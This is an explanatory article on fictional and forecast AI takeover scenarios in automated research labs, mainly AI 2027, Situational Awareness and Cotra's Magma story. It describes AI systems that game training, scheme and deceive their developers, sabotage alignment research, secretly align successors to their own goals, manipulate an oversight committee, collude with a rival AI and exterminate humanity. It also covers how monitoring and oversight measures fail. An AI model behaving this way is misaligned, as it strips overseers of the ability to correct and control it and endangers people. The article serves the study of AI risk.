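# AI takeover scenarios set in an automated AI research lab

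## What is an automated-lab takeover scenario?

An automated-lab takeover scenario is a detailed account of the near future in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company hands its research over to AI systems and loses track of what they are doing, until neither the company nor anyone else can control them. The best known is *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Several short stories follow the same plot. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also argued that automating AI research would speed it up, in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worried about control too, but did not predict a takeover.

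These accounts differ over the company, the year and the ending. They share a mechanism, which starts from the way developers make AI models.

### How developers train a model, and what they cannot see

A modern AI model is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as text, into an output. Developers start with random weights and use an automatic procedure to adjust them a little at a time until the output scores well on some measure. For a language model, the first measure is how well it predicts the next word across roughly an internet's worth of text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions. After that, they use reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a person or program grades the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make better-graded attempts more likely.

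Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), describes this last stage for an imaginary model, Alex, at an imaginary company, Magma. Alex works through episodes, each a string of steps, and some of the steps bring a reward. Training pushes up the discounted sum of rewards to the end of the episode:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for a little less. The rewards may come from a game score, from a check that a piece of code runs, or from a person's opinion of an answer. Only the grade enters the sum, not what the grader had in mind. This usually makes no difference, but if the grader believes something false, a model that knows better gets a higher reward for agreeing than for telling the truth. Cotra uses "playing the training game" to describe the general strategy of behaving in whatever way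 looks best to the graders, whether or not it is what they wanted. Straightforward honesty can at most match the reward from this strategy, and only if the training contains no case in which deceit would get a higher reward.

So good behaviour in training is consistent with at least two kinds of model, and developers cannot infer a model's goals from it. "Goal" here loosely means whatever outcome a system's behaviour steers towards across many situations. The fictional researchers in *AI 2027* suspect that the idea of a model's "true goals" is a great oversimplification, but they have nothing better to replace it with. A company can write down how it wants the model to act and train it to follow that document, but it can't look inside the model to confirm that the training worked. In the story, one model fabricates data early on but does so less and less as its honesty training continues,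 which could mean that it has become more honest or that it has become better at lying. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, could in principle show which is true, but the researchers in the story can make out only fragments.

A model is misaligned if it has goals or habits that differ from those its developers meant to instil. Most misalignment is undramatic, such as flattery or covering up a failed task. Scheming is a more worrying kind, in which a system knowingly hides misaligned goals from its developers while working towards them. People guard against misalignment through oversight, which is whatever they do to find out how a system behaves and to correct it. This includes reading its work, testing it before relying on it, using other models to monitor it, retraining it, and switching it off if necessary.

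### Research as a job for machines

AI improves when companies use more computing power and when they find better algorithms, which get more ability from the same computing power. An automated researcher is an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher with little or no human help. It contributes mainly by finding better algorithms.

AI research is fairly ordinary work. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes it as a loop of reading the literature, thinking up a question, writing and running an experiment, interpreting the result, and starting again. All of this happens on a computer, so an AI doesn't need a robot body or a wet lab to take it over. Some of the field's largest advances were also very small changes, such as the residual connection, which replaces f(x) with f(x) + x. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from a similar view, that much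 of the work is finding optimisations in complicated software.

Automating AI research faces two obstacles. The first is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. It is harder to automate than coding because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while feedback on research choices is slower and vaguer. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore separate two milestones. A superhuman coder does all the coding of the lab's best engineer, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for every mental task in AI research, including choosing what to study. The second obstacle is that experiments need chips and time. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, the research organisation Forethought drew on interviews with AI researchers to identify bottlenecks, including computing power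 for large experiments. Small experiments are only a partial substitute, since some algorithms work at one scale and fail at another.

This is why the progress multiplier is a better measure of research speed than the size of the AI workforce. The multiplier is how many times faster a lab improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 10, ten months of normal progress take one month. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments, so a lab could add thousands of AI coders and still have a modest multiplier.

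In a 1965 passage that Aschenbrenner quotes, I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design still better ones and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The lab scenarios require less than this, at least at first, because their systems only have to be good at AI research and can be mediocre at much else. They also don't require new chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers the case in which better software alone makes AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware.

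### The plot in five steps

1. An AI company automates its coding and then the rest of its research. Human researchers turn into managers of AI teams, and later they have little to add even as managers.
2. Progress speeds up, because each improved system goes to work on the next one.
3. The staff can no longer check the work. It comes faster than they can read it, and more and more of it rests on ideas that no person had.
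4. Misaligned goals persist unseen. Training put them there, and nothing that the staff can observe gives them away.
5. The systems gain power that people cannot take back, in some versions by escaping from the company's computers and in others because companies and governments keep handing them responsibility.

A lapse of oversight occurs somewhere after the third step. After it, people can still give orders but no longer have the knowledge or the means to correct the systems. This can happen well before the takeover. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland summarised the darker ending of his own scenario, in which people still formally approve decisions but have hardly any power left.

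### Why speed and blindness arrive together

A reader can doubt any of these steps separately, but the plot gets its force from the claim that automated research both speeds up progress and weakens the checking. If the two effects had different causes, a lab might face them at different times and deal with each in turn. If they share a cause, people are least able to check the work when there is most of it to check.

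Cotra gave an early and full version of the argument. Magma sets many copies of Alex to work on research, and the copies design better chips, earn money that buys more hardware, and improve their own training, all of which yields more and better copies. Magma's researchers grow "increasingly lost", and Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of events up to 2022. The researchers can no longer judge particular decisions, so they grade Alex on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off. Because Magma is still training Alex on those grades, poor oversight both misses bad behaviour and shapes what Alex learns next.

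In Kokotajlo and his co-authors' *AI 2027*, by April 2027 people need several days to double-check what the newest model does in one. The company has an older model share the checking, which makes the workload manageable but leaves a less capable model supervising a more capable one. The research also makes the model harder to inspect. Up to that point, it has reasoned in a written chain of thought that people can read. The AIs doing the company's research then help find a faster but opaque method, in which the model thinks in long vectors of numbers ("neuralese" in the story), and the staff lose one of their best ways to check it. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment becomes much easier to notice and the story turns more hopeful.

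In an automated lab, AIs also build their own successors. As Lifland explained to AXRP, once AIs have taken over the whole research process, they can align those successors to their own goals instead of the company's.

The obvious reply is that AI can also do the checking, so staff would keep pace if automation sped up checking as much as research. AI companies more or less intend this. Cotra discussed the plan in an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, whose introduction notes that the companies mean to redirect AI labour to safety at the critical time, but that none has committed to a particular share. One reason to expect checking to lag is that a lab can see within days whether a new training method raises a test score, but has no comparable score for whether a model is honest. The common-cause claim therefore depends on the relative speeds of research and checking, which could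 differ between labs.

Fast research and weak checking do not by themselves make AI systems misaligned. If a lab lost track of systems that happened to be well-behaved, no takeover would follow. The scenario therefore also requires that ordinary training leave systems with the wrong goals often enough to matter. Aschenbrenner accepts much of the causal claim but not the grim conclusion, and writes, "I am not a doomer." In the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls controlling much smarter systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that things could easily "go off the rails" during a rapid intelligence explosion.

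### Which works belong

A scenario belongs in this category if automated research inside a lab drives the plot. A rough test is to imagine the story without the automated researchers. If events would unfold in much the same way, the story is a different kind of takeover scenario.

*AI 2027* easily meets the definition and is the only full forecast in the group. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors gave their best guess on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. He gave perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AIs would have the specific goals described in the scenario. The 2027 in the title was the authors' single most likely year at publication, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

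Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, an argued essay, on 4 June 2024. Kannegieter (2024), in a sceptical review, calls it a "book-sized manuscript". It qualifies because automated research drives its argument, although it does not extend to a takeover.

The short stories make weaker claims. Mukobi (2023), in *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, offered a "hasty speculative fiction vignette" of one way things might go within about a year, and expected most of its guesses to prove wrong. Joshua Clymer presents *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) as a worst case, not a prediction. The difference matters because events moving more slowly than described would count against a forecast but hardly against a worst case.

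The well-known extinction scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a borderline case. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the scenario opens at an AI company, Galvanic, which has just finished training a reasoning model called Sable. The setting fits, but the danger comes more from that single model than from a lab that has automated its research, so the scenario is more useful as a comparison than as an example.

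### The forerunners

The method of *AI 2027* goes back to *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a blog post of 6 August 2021. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and carried on to 2026, intending to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia". He complained that most authors instead choose an ending and then arrange the story to reach it. The published part contains no automated lab. Its AIs are too weak to produce useful research ideas except by luck, and when they pursue the wrong goal they do so blatantly. For example, a chatbot that developers reward for long conversations stalls to keep people talking, and the developers notice and change the reward. *AI 2027* added the intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the extra transitions probably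 make *AI 2027* harder to get right.

Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, added a misaligned system that nobody notices, which the 2021 post lacked, and built it from existing machine-learning techniques. A researcher starts an automated search for better learning algorithms and goes out to the bars. Overnight the program comes across old internet texts about an AI, Clippy, that seizes control of its own reward. It works out how large that reward would be and begins to act like Clippy. The decisive change appears on the researcher's graphs as a small bump within the usual noise. The story resembles the later plot in that software is improving software, but it involves a single run by one person rather than a workforce of automated researchers, and the staff miss the danger because they are asleep.

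Cotra's argument of the same year has nearly all the parts of this scenario. Alex, an AI model, trains as a general scientist at one company, Magma. It learns to look safe, speeds up research of every kind, including AI research, and seizes control once human understanding has declined. Cotra argued that a takeover was more likely than not if companies race ahead, existing training methods scale up far enough, and safety efforts stay basic. She did not believe all three assumptions, and she expected the real path to be slower, with more division of labour between models. In her story, Alex stays in a closed setting during training, and the explosion starts only when Magma deploys it to the outside world, whereas in *AI 2027* the explosion begins inside the company, which holds back its strongest models for its own research.

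## What happens in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. The story follows a single plot from mid-2025 until October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against the company. It then splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. The authors found the race more plausible.

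OpenBrain builds five main systems:

| System | First appears | Who can use it | Its goals, in the authors' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | The public, from early 2026 | Often flatters, and lies in a few staged tests |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | OpenBrain only | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | OpenBrain; the public gets a smaller version in July | Misaligned, but not scheming |
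| Agent-4 | September 2027 | OpenBrain only | Scheming |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | OpenBrain, then senior officials, then the public | To make the world safe for Agent-4 |

### OpenBrain automates its research

OpenBrain wants AI that is good at AI research, so that it can stay ahead of its American rivals and of China, whose leading company in the story is DeepCent. Its model Agent-1 is good at many things, especially AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. After competitors match its older public model, the company releases Agent-1, and later a cheaper version. Junior programmers have trouble finding work, people who can manage teams of AIs do very well, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

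Agent-2 never really finishes training, because OpenBrain updates its weights every day using data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste is only on par with that of a 25th percentile OpenBrain scientist. People therefore still choose the direction of the research, and each researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs.

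By March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped find the two advances behind Agent-3, which are opaque reasoning and a training loop called iterated distillation and amplification. In this loop, OpenBrain takes a model, M₀, and uses far more computing power than usual on each problem, by letting M₀ think for longer or running many copies at once. It then trains a new model, M₁, to reach the same answers quickly and with less computing power, and repeats the process with M₁. Early forms of this loop already worked for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In the story, models have become good enough at judging less clear-cut work for the loop to improve many other skills.

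Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By June most of the human staff have nothing useful to add. The best researchers still have some taste that the models lack, but when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply immediately that they tested it three weeks earlier without much success.

### A stolen model and a shrinking circle

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 to itself, citing safety. Its testers have found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection, although they cannot tell from the tests whether it would try. The company also wants the model for its own research. *AI 2027* notes in a footnote that safety researchers had long worried about automated AI research because a company might use it internally and outrun human understanding, whereas OpenBrain treats the danger as a reason to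 tell the public less.

Only a "silo" of 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials knows what Agent-2 can do. Ten of the employees work on alignment and 140 work on making the models more capable. The silo also includes several Chinese spies. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House, and the president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind, and this becomes the standard argument against slowing down.

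The theft also leads to tighter limits on who has access to OpenBrain's work. The government demands security clearances, and some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their access or their jobs. So do employees who sympathise with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the institute isn't told about models used only internally. The public gets its first real look at OpenBrain's progress in July, when the company releases Agent-3-mini and announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability in all areas. Sixty per cent of Americans disapprove of the company.

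This secrecy depends partly on one company being well ahead. Lifland told AXRP that in a closer race, the gap between what a company has and what the public sees would probably be smaller. He and his co-authors chose a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be in front when they started writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but they would have had to rewrite much of the story to reflect that.

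### How Agent-4 gets its goals

Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies. Agent-4 is also the first system in the story that schemes. *AI 2027* attributes the scheming to the order in which OpenBrain trains its models and to what each stage rewards.

OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 on internet text. The resulting model is harmless and can imitate almost any writer, but it has no settled character. OpenBrain then trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, following a document called the Spec. This training works, and the model acquires a fairly stable identity.

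OpenBrain then trains the model to complete long tasks, which distorts its values. Ideas such as honesty get in the way of high scores, so the model interprets them more loosely and stops counting convenient phrasings as lies. It may also start to weigh its values differently and accept lying when a task requires it. At first, a model may gather information and resources, or impress people, in order to be a better assistant. Working through that justification each time uses computing power and sometimes slows the model down, so training gradually removes it, and the model comes to gather resources for their own sake.

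Better grading could prevent some of this, but OpenBrain's graders can check honesty only in a fairly narrow range of technical work. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) assumed that about 95 per cent of the company's research effort and experimental computing power goes into making the models more capable. The resulting pressure leads training to favour models that believe whatever suits the company. In his example, the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 concludes that humanity would be better off if AI advanced more slowly. Thinking about this takes time away from its task, and staff who noticed would probably treat it as a bug.

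The three systems show successive stages of this process:

- **Agent-2** is mostly aligned, though it flatters people and repeats the company line.
- **Agent-3** is misaligned but has no plot against anyone. It is honest where training can check, and otherwise does what looks good to its overseers. It makes some attempt to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but fails for the same reasons as the human staff. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety.
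- **Agent-4** starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much heavier training, largely in huge teams of copies that work on long projects. It ends up with drives to write code that works and to find problems quickly, and also to gain knowledge and power.

Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary research. But the collective tries to preserve itself and extend its influence, much as human organisations do, because influence helps with nearly everything else. It understands that OpenBrain wants something different and is willing to deceive the company. It doesn't hate people. AI 2027 compares its lack of concern for human wishes to most people's attitude to insects.

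Kokotajlo set out six possibilities for what an AI like Agent-3 might pursue: the written Spec, the developers' real intentions, a distorted version of either, reward itself, things that tended to go with reward in training, or something else. The story mainly uses the fifth, with power and knowledge as the things that went with reward. He also raised the objection that following the Spec would usually earn high scores too, so training might just as well produce a model that follows it. The likelihood of the story's outcome therefore depends largely on how often the graders reward something that the Spec forbids, which can't be determined from the story.

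Lifland told AXRP that the team had no numerical model of alignment like the ones it built for research speed. He said it worked out each system's goals at a whiteboard, and that the decision to make the AIs misaligned probably just reflected the team's typical view from the start. This part of the scenario is useful as a detailed explanation of how ordinary training could go wrong, but it gives little independent reason to think that it will.

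### The memo and the committee

Agent-4 does not try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 as long as it seems trustworthy. Agent-4 plans to align Agent-5 to itself instead of to the Spec. Lifland added in the AXRP interview that the leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones that stayed. An AI inside the company could end up directing the company and then the government. He thought escape would make more sense for an AI that could not align its successor.

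In September, tests suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and worried researchers circulate a memo. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. Agent-4 also already has a large role in running the company, including its cybersecurity.

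A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas. Allied governments realise they have been seeing obsolete models, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House fears both Agent-4 and OpenBrain's power, so it expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest.

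The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project relies on Agent-4, and that trusting it any longer risks a takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

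AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the plot notes that the company leaders and defence officials on the committee would lose a lot of power by slowing down. They vote 6–4 to slow down in one ending, where humans keep control, and 6–4 to carry on in the other.

### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. When it begins work on Agent-5, it faces its own alignment problem, because its goals are a jumble of drives that it doesn't fully understand. It puts off sorting them out by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 can do most of this work openly, because research on aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like research on aligning it to the Spec.

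Agent-4 manages to align its successor, although humans failed to align Agent-4. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland attributed this mainly to effort. He guessed that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could, after adjusting for quality. It might also be easier to pass on goals that an AI already has than to instil different ones. He agreed, though, that if alignment is hard for people, this is some reason to expect it to be hard for AIs.

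Agent-5 is ready in November 2027. It has access to the company's internal messages and is better at office politics than any group of people, so the Oversight Committee sees plenty of evidence for trusting it and none against. China's leader, frightened by his experts' warnings about misalignment, offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the president turns him down. By December, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress can use Agent-5, and most people with access do so for hours a day.

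Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup at this point, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gives good advice, trades favours and waits. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, deliberately avoided giving Agent-5 unlimited powers of persuasion. The organisation argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because important people already believe it is safe, find it extremely useful, and are worried about China and the voters.

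The public gets Agent-5 in 2028, and the economy booms. People lose their jobs, but the government manages the change so well that they don't much mind. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones with few regulations. AI systems there direct human workers, who build factories, which build robots, which build more factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

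AI 2027 estimates that this robot economy would double in size in about a year even without trading with the human economy, which takes around twenty years to double. One of its reference points is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. That is only a loose guide, because a car factory doesn't make more car factories, but AI 2027 also notes that plants and insects can double in weeks.

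By 2029 both sides have so many new weapons that they agree to a treaty. Each will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a new system that the two existing AIs design together and that is supposed to serve both countries and everyone else. In principle the two sides don't need to trust each other, because each side's own machines would enforce the deal. The treaty fails because China's AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. It and Agent-5 have already agreed to support each other against humans, and they design Consensus-1 as a compromise between their own goals.

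Life is comfortable for a while. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a generous basic income. The robot economy keeps growing until it needs the land where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Consensus-1 keeps scans of the victims' brains. Laboratories and datacentres cover the Earth, and bioengineered humanlike creatures sit in offices all day, approving of the results, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

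Lifland told AXRP that the AI waits until 2030 because it wants to be sure that it can manage without people, and loses very little by waiting. He was less sure that it would kill everyone. He put the chance of a misaligned AI doing so at under 50 per cent, and said that many of his co-authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story. Keeping people alive would require very little from such an AI, so even a slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them. The authors were more confident that people would lose control than that they would all die.

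### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined them around mid-year, and Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done for his 2021 post, asking what would happen next rather than aiming for a particular outcome. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

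Lifland told AXRP that a scenario written by always choosing the most likely next event will have too few surprises. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any one month is that it doesn't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. The authors tried to correct for this, but Lifland thought they probably hadn't gone far enough.

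They also drew on their tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies, governments and others. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The writers chose that point because it was the last in the story that seemed to them anything like a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the AI does what people intend and sometimes it is misaligned, and a few games lead to a world war. The exercises helped the writers think through how people might react, but they couldn't test whether a superhuman coder would exist by 2027, since every game begins with one.

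Dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work commented on drafts of AI 2027. The acknowledgements include both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, so being listed doesn't mean agreeing with the forecast.

AI Futures Project's *Research* page offers five supplements in support of the story, on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after the superhuman coder, AI goals and security. Lifland told AXRP that, roughly speaking, the forecasts of computing power and AI goals came first and the story was written to fit them. The forecasts of timelines and later progress came after the story and mostly explained reasoning already in it, although the forecast of later progress did affect the spacing of the milestones. Moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting.

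Alexander's announcement of the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year, which helps explain why the scenario kept that date. His median was later because he also gave considerable probability to much later dates. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures the team considered plausible would be slower.

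## What do Situational Awareness and the short stories describe?

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), published ten months before *AI 2027*, argues for a similar intelligence explosion but has no characters or plot. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, counted 50,000 words over 165 pages and cautioned that much of it was speculation and projection. Aschenbrenner says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

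He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. By his own account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial interest in the future he forecast.

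### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms add as much again. Over four years, the two together add four orders of magnitude, equivalent to 10,000 times the computing power. He also counts "unhobbling", his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can work through a long task.

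Aschenbrenner writes that models went from roughly a preschooler's ability to a smart high-school student's in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that another jump of that size would bring AGI by about 2027. By AGI he means something like a remote worker as intelligent as the smartest people. Researchers can measure the trends in computing power and algorithms, but the comparison with schoolchildren is only an impression. The forecast depends heavily on that comparison, because it is the basis for concluding that another 10,000-fold increase would produce a machine that can do an AI researcher's job.

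The company then sets its AGI to work on AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expects enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, and asks the reader to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a leading OpenAI researcher. The company would only have to train one AI researcher and then copy it. Each copy could read every paper in the field and learn from every experiment the lab had ever run. He thinks they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He accepts that they would run short of computing power for experiments, which is one reason he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion overnight.

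Full automation probably wouldn't come all at once, because AI systems are better at some parts of the job than others. Situational Awareness describes a more gradual version in which AI engineers with blind spots speed up the work in 2026 or 2027. About a year later, AI systems can do more than 90 per cent of the research, but the parts that still need people slow it down. Full automation follows in 2028 or 2029 and leads to superintelligence. Because of this unevenness, an AI that matches people at its weakest part of the job will already be far better than them at coding and other skills that are easier to train. The lab would therefore have to align a system that was already superhuman in many ways before it could safely hand over its research.

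The explosion then spreads beyond the lab. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to solve robotics, which he regards as mainly a software problem, and to speed up science, industry and weapons design. He compares the advantage they would give to that of Hernán Cortés, who conquered an Aztec empire of several million with about 500 Spaniards. He writes that whoever controls superintelligence, whether a person or an AI, could quite possibly overthrow the US government.

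### Why human feedback stops working

When Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*, developers aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people grade the models' outputs. In the chapter *Superalignment*, he credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success but argues that it "will predictably break down" as AI systems get smarter, because it relies on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad.

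Aschenbrenner gives the example of a superhuman AI that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. The company asks a human rater whether the code contains a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in for an attacker. The rater can't tell, so the company has no rating it can use to reinforce or penalise the AI's behaviour in training. Aschenbrenner saw early signs of this problem in 2024. Labs already had to hire expert programmers to judge ChatGPT's code, and pay for human labelling had risen within a few years from a few dollars to around $100 an hour for the hardest questions.

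Aschenbrenner thinks of alignment mostly as adding side constraints, such as not lying and not breaking the law. Suppose a company trains an AI by trial and error to run a business and make as much money as it can over a year. Fraud can be profitable, so training may strengthen it unless someone notices and penalises it, and nobody will if the AI's dealings are too complicated to follow. He regards getting an AI to obey such constraints as a separate problem from deciding which values it should have. Developers don't yet know how to make a very powerful system reliably follow any rule, even one as simple as obeying the law.

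Cotra's Alex and OpenBrain's Agent-4 go wrong in much this way, but Aschenbrenner leaves the outcome open. The systems might be harmless by default, perhaps because they never form long-term goals. There might be isolated failures, such as an automated researcher falsifying a result or a model copying itself out of the company's datacentre. At the extreme, superintelligent systems might conspire to cut humans out, suddenly or gradually.

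Situational Awareness presents an intelligence explosion as the most worrying time to face these problems. In perhaps less than a year, a lab would go from systems that people can judge to systems that they can't, and from failures that embarrass the company to failures that could be catastrophic. It would have little time to learn from small mistakes. Progress might also come in large jumps. Full-size training runs take months, so automated researchers might save up improvements from small experiments and do only one or two big runs during the explosion. Each model would then be far more capable than the one before, with no intermediate models for the staff to study.

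### Getting AI to align AI

The first stage of Aschenbrenner's two-stage plan, which he calls "muddling through", is for people to align AI systems only somewhat smarter than they are. He compares this to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and compares supervising a true superintelligence to a first-grader doing the same job.

Aschenbrenner suggests several methods for the first stage and doesn't expect any of them to be enough alone. Judging work is easier than producing it, so experts can catch a good deal of misbehaviour in work they couldn't have done themselves. Other AI systems can also help, since a person who would never find one bad line of code in a million might be able to confirm it after an AI pointed it out. He is less hopeful about this when the AI's ideas are completely beyond the person, as quantum physics would be for someone who understood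 only Newtonian physics.

For those cases he puts more hope in generalisation. A model that has learned to be honest about things people can check might also be honest about things they can't. He and his colleagues at OpenAI tested something similar by having a small, weak model supervise a larger, more capable one. He reports that this closed some of the gap between them, but far from all of it, and admits that he may be biased in favour of his own line of research. The experiment also leaves out the central problem in the takeover stories, in which the stronger model tries to mislead the weaker one.

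Labs could also learn from a model's written chain of thought. Aschenbrenner thinks the first AGIs may well reason in English, but models will almost certainly have stopped by the end of the intelligence explosion. He also hopes for a kind of lie detector based on the parts of a network that become active when the model lies. Another proposal is to plant bad behaviour in a model on purpose and see whether safety training removes it.

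In the second stage, the lab uses the AI systems it has aligned to help align their successors. Aschenbrenner doesn't think people could align a true superintelligence directly, but by this point they would have millions of automated researchers better than the best human ones. He wants labs to be willing to use a large share of their computing power for alignment, and to have very high confidence in their methods before each tenfold step up.

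This only works if the first stage has succeeded. If the staff can't tell whether an AI is honest, they can't rely on what it tells them about alignment. Aschenbrenner makes this point and accepts that alignment research may be harder to automate than other AI research. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the plan fails because the staff rely on an AI whose honesty they can't verify.

In case alignment does fail, Aschenbrenner recommends several further defences:

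- The lab keeps its computers cut off from outside networks.
- Trusted but weaker models monitor the stronger ones, which might take as much computing power as the work itself.
- Developers leave biology and chemistry out of the training data, so that a rogue model would know less about making weapons.
- For as long as possible, they avoid the kinds of training most likely to give a model long-term goals.

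Aschenbrenner doubts that such measures would contain a true superintelligence, but thinks they would leave more room for error. He also writes that labs are not on track to have them, and that no lab has shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

### The government steps in

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He explains why in the chapter *The Project*, comparing leaving superintelligence to a start-up with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thinks the government will react as it did to Covid in early 2020, when officials dismissed the danger for weeks and then shut down the country. The trigger might be an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have got into the leading labs.

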